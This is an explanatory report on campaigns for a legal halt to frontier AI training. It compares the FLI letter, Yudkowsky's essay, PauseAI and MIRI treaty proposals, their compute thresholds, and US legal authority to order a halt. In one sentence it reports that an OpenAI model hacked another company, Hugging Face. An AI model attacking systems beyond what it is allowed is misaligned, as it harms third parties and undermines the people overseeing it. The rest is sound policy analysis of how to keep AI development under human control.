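# Pause advocates' demands that governments legally halt frontier AI training

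## What the campaigners asked governments to do

Since March 2023, campaigners have asked governments to legally halt the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They argue that the companies building these systems do not know how to control them, and that competition keeps any one company from stopping alone. Three texts set out the main versions of the demand. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded to it the same month with an essay in TIME. The third text is a policy proposal (2024) from PauseAI, a protest movement that started in 2023.

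All three aim at training. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months on many chips, that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size by its compute, the total number of arithmetic steps it uses. Each step is one FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion steps. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the frontier systems of 2023 are well behind those of 2026. A moratorium is a ban that governments impose for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. The campaigners argue for a legal ban because a company in a voluntary pause can resume early without legal penalty.

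### The three demands

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed its letter to AI labs, calling on all of them to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. FLI asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" only if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk.

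About a week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) set out the limits of the request. AI research in general could continue, and so could the use of any system already on the market. To explain "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute said that compute is a good proxy for power and that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold, which it did not specify.

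Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought FLI was asking for too little. In TIME he wrote that the moratorium on large training runs "needs to be indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of graphics chips (GPUs) that companies use to train AI, cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower that cap over time as training methods improve. He also wanted them to track every GPU sold, make agreements to keep the work from moving abroad and, as a last resort, launch airstrikes on a rogue data centre. He considered one exception, for systems trained only on biology problems and never on internet text, but said he would drop it if it complicated anything.

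PauseAI wants a halt to the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. Its proposal would therefore rule out even a perfectly safe superintelligence controlled by one company or country, and if the safety problem proved unsolvable, the halt would be permanent. PauseAI says individual countries "can and should" act now, especially the United States, or just California, because nearly all the leading companies are there. But it does not expect any country to give up its competitive advantage for long while others keep training, so it argues that a lasting halt must be global, under a treaty among all UN member states. These proposals come from the international organisation, while PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leaders and approach, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety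 needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*.

| Text | Addressee | Scope | Duration | Condition for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | AI labs; governments if the labs do not act | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None stated |
| TIME essay | Governments, acting together | All large training runs, military ones included | Indefinite | None stated |
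| PauseAI proposal | Single countries now; all UN members by treaty | Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Open-ended | Safety and democratic control |

### Why a law and not a promise

The case for a compulsory halt depends on how dangerous the technology is. Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people under present conditions, everyone on Earth will die. He argues that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, that a system that does not care will use the world for other ends, and that people would lose a fight with it. FLI's 2023 letter said only that nobody, including the makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control" these systems, and that developers should therefore be confident of the effects before they build. A reader can accept this and still think extinction very unlikely. The fact that nobody has shown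 these systems to be safe is a decent reason for six months of work on safety protocols, but a worldwide halt with no end date needs something closer to Yudkowsky's view, or at least a substantial probability that he is right.

If one laboratory stops, its rivals carry on, so the danger remains and the laboratory falls behind. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all stopped, but each does worse by stopping alone. Yudkowsky wrote that many AI researchers privately expect a catastrophe but keep working because others would go on without them. The Future of Life Institute guessed in its FAQ that the labs would themselves like a pause but might feel pressure to continue.

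By 2026 the labs were confirming what outsiders had said about their motives in 2023. In June, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that competitors would simply overtake a company that halted alone. The headline overstates Anthropic's position, which was that the world should have the option of slowing down. Its testimony warrants a little skepticism, since "we can't stop unless everyone does" is a convenient thing for a company to believe. Companies can stop briefly, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) mentions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Sam Altman described a partial halt at OpenAI, where he is chief executive, after one of its models hacked another company, Hugging Face. For a halt lasting years, the claim that a company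 can't stop alone looks sound.

Campaigners also claim that only the state can bind every laboratory at once. The companies could instead agree among themselves, and in September 2026 they moved slightly in that direction. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown, with public support from Musk and Altman. But any company could leave such an agreement without penalty, and competitors who agree to slow down together may run into antitrust law, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, noted that summer. Voluntary restraint also has a poor record. More than 30,000 people signed the FLI letter, but on its first anniversary Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused. If anything they have sped up".

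The argument favours law over promises and, because states also compete, international law over national law. A halt in the United States alone would bind most of the leading companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue training. Anthropic drew the same conclusion in its June report. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company thought a real pause would need several companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

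### The cost of delay, and what comes after six months

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a Brookings Institution commentary, raises six objections to the FLI letter. Four concern legal authority, enforcement, the definition of a banned system and foreign competition. The other two would apply even if governments could solve those problems.

One objection is that a government halt would postpone all of AI's benefits. The commentary argues that AI will help with drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and education, and in ways nobody can foresee. FLI's first reply is that its request was narrow. People could have kept using every system already on the market, so a pause would have delayed only what the next models added. Aguirre, who was then FLI's executive director, later went further. He saw no reason to think that the benefits required far more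 powerful and opaque systems, and wanted investment in narrow, controllable ones.

The view that delaying AI would lose little was easier to hold in March 2024 than it is now. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, in a comment published with the staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes AI that makes breakthroughs at the frontier of mathematics and speeds up scientific research. GPT-4 could not do this, and a halt in 2023 would have delayed the AI that can. The better reply is that the lost benefits, though real, are small compared with the danger. Grace (2026) takes this view in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a halt is unlikely to last extremely long because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

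Grace offers this as a quickly written impression, and there is at least one awkward precedent. Aguirre points out that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 effectively shut down the American nuclear energy industry. He meant this as a warning to regulate before an accident rather than after, but it is also a case of a rich country setting aside a useful technology for decades.

The other objection is what Brookings calls the "What Next?" problem. As the six months ran out, people would disagree about whether to extend the moratorium, lift it or replace it with different rules, and companies could not plan their hiring or research in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute partly conceded this in its FAQ. It hoped the racing companies would use the time to coordinate, but admitted that the measures in its letter would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was supposed to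 build political will for those measures. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on safety rules and then went back to work. The comparison makes the letter's proposal look more realistic than it was, since the biologists were not racing one another to sell a product.

FLI argued that foreign competitors could not catch up in six months. This is probably right, but the argument depends on the pause being short, and Yudkowsky objected that six months was too short. He wrote in TIME that more than 60 years passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half that time, thirty years or more. Researchers would also have to succeed on the first serious attempt, he argued, because a failure would leave nobody to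 learn from it. He would have backed a six-month moratorium if there were a plan for survival that needed only six months, but he said no such plan existed.

Because an indefinite halt has no end date, the dispute is over who may decide that the danger has passed. PauseAI would give that decision to an international agency with the power to approve new training runs, while Yudkowsky's essay does not specify who would make it.

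### How the demands changed

No laboratory paused, and by September 2023 the Future of Life Institute's main request was for government action, which the original letter had proposed as a fallback. The recommendations in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) include registering large accumulations of computing power, auditing powerful systems and requiring licences to deploy them. Aguirre wanted governments to be able to steer development and to halt it when it became dangerous: "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now." Six months later he wrote that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside" and appealed to lawmakers.

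On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) again called for a prohibition in its Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the one-sentence statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. More than 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

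The 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models, whereas the statement covers a kind of system that nobody had yet built, so a company could keep training larger models as long as they fell short of that. The ban would last until two conditions are met rather than for six months, and no one in particular is responsible for imposing it. The signatories interpret the statement differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, complained that the statement gave no details of how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details.

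FLI published a poll alongside the statement. The result relevant to a ban is that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. From that 5%, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, since someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

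In March 2026 FLI and PauseAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), together with unions and church groups. The text, which also appears on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence. This is a narrower ban than PauseAI's own, but its organisers are comfortable supporting such measures. In their 2026 account of the organisation, da Rui and Fournes write that a pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", and that they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. They organise around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. They still want a binding treaty and do not consider a pause by one country alone a long-term solution. To make the same point, the French group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy to the Chinese one, as Boero (2026) reported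 in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris*.

Two texts from late September 2026 pull in opposite directions. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asks every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and shut companies out of the market if they fail basic safety requirements. The only outright halt he requests is on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. (A day earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.)

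Five days later, a coalition of more than 60 civil society organisations and experts asked for far more (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). In their statement, reprinted in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), they ask governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and to start negotiating a binding agreement. They also want companies to stop deploying it. FLI had not asked for limits on existing products in 2023, but a ban on sale would cover any that fit the coalition's loose definition of frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm.

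The coalition's reasons are also wider than extinction, and include fraud, surveillance, weapons and the loss of entry-level jobs. So are its five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

- independent certification of models before release
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental duties, with civil and criminal liability behind them
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control
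- strict controls in critical sectors such as health and finance

Governments could meet most of these conditions by passing laws, so this moratorium's end is easier to picture than that of one that waits for a scientific consensus.

### The staff letter of July 2026

These demands differ from the request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026. Like PauseAI, the signatories warned that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But they asked only for the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let the world control the speed of that research. "It is not a call to stop", Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff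 ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the tools would make it possible to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Amodei signed it. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, also signed. He had criticised the 2025 statement for lacking detail and said it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down. About 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combined signed, by a rough count that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, though the signatories include many chief scientists and founders. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was "softpedaling", given that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2% or 90%. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, replied that it was deliberately soft so that people who would never have signed a call for a pause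 could sign it.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a public petition from the same season, takes an intermediate position. It calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" now, but it too stops short of demanding a halt. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

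## Which training would be banned

A law that bans only some AI training needs a threshold that a court can apply, preferably before training starts. "More powerful than GPT-4" is a poor threshold because power has no unit. If a new system writes better code than GPT-4 but worse French, two honest experts could disagree about whether it is legal. The Future of Life Institute also described its request in its FAQ as a pause on "models larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones.

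Compute, the institute's suggested proxy, is easier to judge. Engineers can estimate it beforehand from a model's size and the amount of text it will learn from, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips and hours the run took. Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* also called for a limit on compute, one that would fall over time. Neither he nor the institute gave a figure, but PauseAI and MIRI have since given some.

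### PauseAI's three tests

In October 2024 PauseAI spelled out what it meant by "more powerful than GPT-4". Unless the developer could guarantee safety, its treaty would forbid the training of any general AI model that met one of three tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- expected capabilities beyond those of GPT-4

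The third test only repeats the phrase it is supposed to define. In February 2025 PauseAI replaced it with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%. PauseAI also changed its main demand to a "temporary" pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". Instead of requiring every UN member state to sign the treaty, it now proposed a faster process that no single country could veto.

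Both versions also set a much lower threshold above which an international agency would have to approve new training runs. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, which OpenAI's GPT-2 already exceeded in 2019.

PauseAI's newer version, published in April 2026, would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of even a safe superhuman system. In *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, PauseAI Germany asks for "technical thresholds" above which developers would need approval, but does not specify the numbers.

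The three tests of 2025 cover different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). A developer who wants the best model for a given budget uses about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 10^12 parameters would then learn from 2 × 10^13 tokens and need 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times PauseAI's compute limit. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would reach the compute limit at about 290 billion parameters, well below the parameter limit.

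The parameter test matters mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has slightly more than 10^12 parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training would take about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the compute limit, so it would be banned only because of its parameter count.

PauseAI would forbid training some models that fall below its limits on parameters and computing power, because it also sets a limit on expected exam scores. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has roughly 120 billion parameters and took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Training a similar model would still be banned if it were likely to score above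 86% on the MMLU exam, an ordinary score for a good model by 2025.

The exam test comes closest to what campaigners worry about, but it is the hardest to enforce. It depends on an expected score, and PauseAI does not specify whose expectation counts. A developer would have an incentive to predict a score below the limit, such as 85%. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

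By contrast, the approval rule is easy to apply, but it covers a great deal of harmless work. By the same rule of thumb, training a one-billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 chip can perform in three or four days. Students and small firms would need an international agency's permission for experiments about 80,000 times smaller than the training runs PauseAI wants to ban.

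### MIRI's limits

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their proposal as a full treaty text. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over its code, give supervised access to its data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. The limit for post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the treaty, would be 10^23 FLOP. Governments would also have to register every chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. A technical body could make exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

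Yudkowsky now also has a starting figure for his ceiling on training compute. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, has a draft treaty whose Article IV uses the same thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

The MIRI text defines its terms much more carefully than PauseAI's. Developers could not lower their FLOP count by switching to a different number format, because the higher of two counts would apply. The draft's real target is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Courts could not test for that ability, so the treaty would presume that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build ASI, and an accuser would only have to prove the FLOP count.

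PauseAI's test counts all the compute that has gone into a model, while MIRI's counts each run separately. Under MIRI's test, a developer could train one model in many runs, each below 10^22 FLOP, and argue that none of them broke the law. A court might well reject that argument, but the text should settle the question.

The limit on clusters exists because the limit on training would be hard to enforce without it. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, and a real training run gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume a faster number format and 50% of full speed. Few people would attempt a run of either length. A company with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

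*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four other proposals that set the line far higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, as would PauseAI. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and a 2025 proposal by Aguirre would both ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25.

| Proposal | Ban begins at | Approval or licence begins at | Time to reach the ban on 100,000 H100s |
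|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours |
| PauseAI | 10^25 FLOP | 1 billion parameters, or about 10^20 FLOP | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 9 to 10 months |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 9 to 10 months |

Proposals with the same general aim therefore set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. The higher limits come with licensing below them, so the gap is less damning than it looks, but it shows how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. They chose low ones because they think a limit set too high could be fatal, while one set too low would only be expensive.

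### A limit at GPT-4's level today

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above their limit of 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. A ban at GPT-4's level would have kept the frontier where it was in March 2023, but now it would limit new training to well below the frontier.

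MIRI's draft allows companies to keep running existing models, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using models whose weights (the trained parameters) are already public. The best models would all predate the ban, and newcomers could not legally build equals, which might benefit the owners of the existing ones. A law that took effect after a long public debate would also give companies a reason to finish their biggest training runs before the deadline.

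Companies would then have a strong reason to keep improving the models they already had, so MIRI has a separate limit for post-training. PauseAI has no such limit. Read literally, its compute test would forbid any further training of a general model that had already passed 10^25 FLOP, even a small safety fix, unless the developer could guarantee the model's safety.

Scher and colleagues answer that arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the two superpowers to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. But the signatories got rid of the ships and warheads that exceeded the limit, while MIRI's treaty would leave the most powerful models running.

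### Why the line has to move

In its line-drawing objection, Brookings asked what size of system the ban would cover, which metric would define that size, who would measure it and whether anyone could write the rule without loopholes. The later proposals resolve most of these questions tolerably well. They use FLOP as the metric and have inspectors do the measuring, and the remaining loopholes are the sort that lawyers routinely close.

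Brookings also asked about related technologies that might make it possible to build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training. This question is much harder to answer. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a 10^25-FLOP model with less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the threshold of every ban in the table. The rate could also rise if AI systems take over more of the research. And a limit on training compute does not account for gains from letting a finished model think for longer, as OpenAI's o1 does.

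Yudkowsky proposed to keep lowering the compute limit. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* similarly calls for compute thresholds and a procedure to lower them as algorithms improve. In MIRI's draft, the technical body would lower the limits, guided by tests of models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is a sensible way to keep the limits up to date, but it gives a veto over lowering them to each of the two countries with the most to gain from high limits.

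Even without a veto, lowering the limits would eventually stop working. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement, the ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in a little over four years. The cluster limit would have to fall too, from 16 H100-equivalents to about a fifth of one after four years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so by then the law would cover ordinary home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that hidden clusters would become too small to find long before that. Training a 10^24-FLOP model on 16 unregistered chips takes five years today. If governments left the limits unchanged, five years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week.

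### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to restrict research as well as training, though they admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden gains in efficiency, such as the transformer, as well as the steady yearly ones. The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, and Ho and colleagues estimate that it alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues also worry that somebody will find a very different way of building AI that needs far less compute. Regulators who lowered compute limits on a schedule would have little warning of either kind of advance.

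The proposed treaty would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be banned. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

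PauseAI wants governments to consider similar limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improving hardware, in case superintelligence one day becomes trainable on consumer machines. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* gives ALBERT as its example of a software advance, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT with 18 times fewer parameters. The example is weaker than it sounds because ALBERT reuses the same parameters across layers, which shrinks the model without reducing computation by as much. If anything, ALBERT is a reason not to measure models by their parameter count.

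The basic argument for restricting research still seems right. If compute and algorithms both make AI more capable, a law that limits only compute would just delay more capable AI, and not for very long by the 2024 estimate. A halt lasting decades would require something like MIRI's research ban, and campaigners who find that ban unacceptable should probably ask for a shorter halt.

But the research ban brings back the vagueness that FLOP limits were supposed to remove. Part of the draft's test for restricted research is whether a new method would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", which a court would find much harder to judge than whether a training run exceeded 10^24 FLOP. Many useful ideas would be hard to classify, since a cheaper way to train a drug-discovery model may also work for a general one. Scher and colleagues would leave the hard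 cases to a research division of the technical body. They cite as precedent American nuclear law, which treats information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

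## Who in the United States has the legal power to order a halt

FLI's letter, Yudkowsky's essay and PauseAI's proposal cite no existing American statute that would permit a halt, so in effect they call for new law. How much new law is needed affects how soon a halt could start, because Congress can take years to pass a bill, far longer than a president needs to sign an order.

The Future of Life Institute's policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023) describes something closer to a legal mechanism. It recommends that governments let companies access large amounts of computing power only after a comprehensive risk assessment. A national agency would decide which systems to oversee and would have the authority to demand impact assessments and act on them. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness.

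A regulator could halt training under this scheme by rejecting every risk assessment, but legislatures would have to create the scheme first. Liability is a weaker tool because it makes dangerous training more expensive without forbidding it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it owns, and if the catastrophe Yudkowsky expects happened, no one would be alive to sue.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit whose president had signed the FLI letter, tried to use existing law. In the same week as the letter, it filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asking it to investigate OpenAI and stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. In July 2023 the press reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over its handling of personal data and its chatbot's false statements about people. The FTC did not order OpenAI to stop, and the company kept releasing new models.

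Even a sympathetic FTC would have struggled to stop training. The FTC can act against a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A model still in training has no consumers, which may be why the complaint was about releases.

### Existing federal powers

Brookings argued in 2023 that no federal or state body had clear authority to impose a moratorium on training, and that a moratorium from either an agency or Congress would face an immediate court challenge. Its only example of an agency was the FTC, and it pointed out that the commission exists partly to protect competition, while a moratorium would make competitors stop and restart at the same time. Several other powers initially look more promising than the FTC's.

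The Defense Production Act of 1950 has come closest to providing this power. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the act requiring companies to report their largest training runs to the government, along with their security measures and safety test results. He relied on the government's power to collect information about industries that matter to national defence, and that power doesn't let the government forbid training. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

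Other parts of the Act give the president more power. The president may require companies to fill defence orders first and may allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. An inventive lawyer could argue that this allows the president to direct AI chips away from training. But to control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. And because Congress passed the Act to increase production, a court would probably be reluctant to allow its use to keep chips idle. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a halt lasting years would need Congress's help anyway.

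The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or regulate a wide range of transactions. The threat must come largely from abroad, and the property involved must be subject to some foreign interest. A president could use the Act against a Chinese laboratory's American assets, or perhaps against foreign customers who rent American chips. It would be much harder to use against an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas. The Act also exempts informational materials, which is partly why federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under it in 2020.

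Recent Supreme Court rulings make it riskier to stretch old statutes like these. In 2021 the Court ended a federal moratorium on evictions because the health agency that imposed it lacked clear authority from Congress. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held that the 1977 Act does not let a president impose tariffs, although the Act mentions regulating imports. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly to delegate a power of great economic and political importance. The power to shut down frontier AI training would surely count as such a power.

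Since 2022, export controls have required a Commerce Department licence to send many advanced chips abroad, but FLI's brief noted that the requirement applies only to certain destinations and therefore does not cover large training runs inside the United States. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export, so the government could use the rules to keep some foreign engineers off a domestic project. This might slow a laboratory considerably, but it would not make the training illegal.

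A president could also try to order a halt without a statute. President Truman acted without one in 1952, when he had his commerce secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and had chosen not to. If Congress voted down a bill to halt AI training, a company fighting a presidential halt could make the same argument. A president could still stop the government's own training runs, including military ones, since these are under his command.

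Brookings therefore still looks right about the executive branch, though the branch has more influence than its legal powers suggest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. They also describe approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach. Companies that want government contracts and export licences may comply without asking whether they have to, but they are much less likely to accept an indefinite halt to their main business for the same reasons.

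### What Congress could do

Congress is in a far stronger position. Its power to regulate interstate commerce probably covers frontier training, which uses chips, electricity and data from many states to make a product for a national market. Brookings noted that this power "also has limits", and the Supreme Court has struck down federal laws on matters such as guns near schools, where it saw no economic activity. But in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress forbid people to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because home growing affects the national market. On that reasoning, Congress could probably ban training on a hobbyist's own computer too.

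Companies might also demand compensation, since the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. The nearest precedent favours the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. AI companies could still use their data centres to run existing models, which weakens their claim further. But a permanent ban would be harder to defend than a six-month one.

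The more serious objection rests on the First Amendment. Brookings saw a "good (though untested) argument" that a company that has lawfully assembled a dataset has a constitutional right to train a model on it. This argument has some merit, because courts have treated computer code as speech and have protected gathering information as well as publishing it.

A limit on compute applies regardless of what the training data contain or what the model would output. Courts usually judge such laws by asking whether the government has an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and whether the law restricts much more speech than it needs to. In January 2025 the Supreme Court used a test of this kind to uphold the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and it deferred heavily to Congress on national security. A ban on the largest training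 runs would have a decent chance of surviving, especially if Congress had first collected evidence of the danger. PauseAI's exam-score test would be easier to challenge than its compute test, because it would ban a model for how many questions it could answer correctly.

PauseAI's proposed limits on publishing algorithms would be much harder to defend legally. A government that forbids a researcher to publish a cheaper way of training models is suppressing a text because of the ideas in it. PauseAI suggests enforcing the limits the way governments ban "illegal pornographic media", but the comparison doesn't work in American law. The Supreme Court allowed bans on child pornography because making it involves the abuse of children, and developing a training algorithm involves no such abuse. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Court also refused to let the government create new categories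 of unprotected speech by weighing the value of the speech against its harm.

Nuclear secrets are a better comparison. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it. Even a judge sympathetic to the government would find it harder to suppress a general method for training models than a bomb design, because most of the method's uses are harmless. This is a problem for anyone who wants a long halt, which would need limits on research as well as on compute, because Congress can probably restrict compute but not the publication of research.

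### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, Congress has passed none of the bills that would let the government halt frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues compare three serious bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none would simply stop training.

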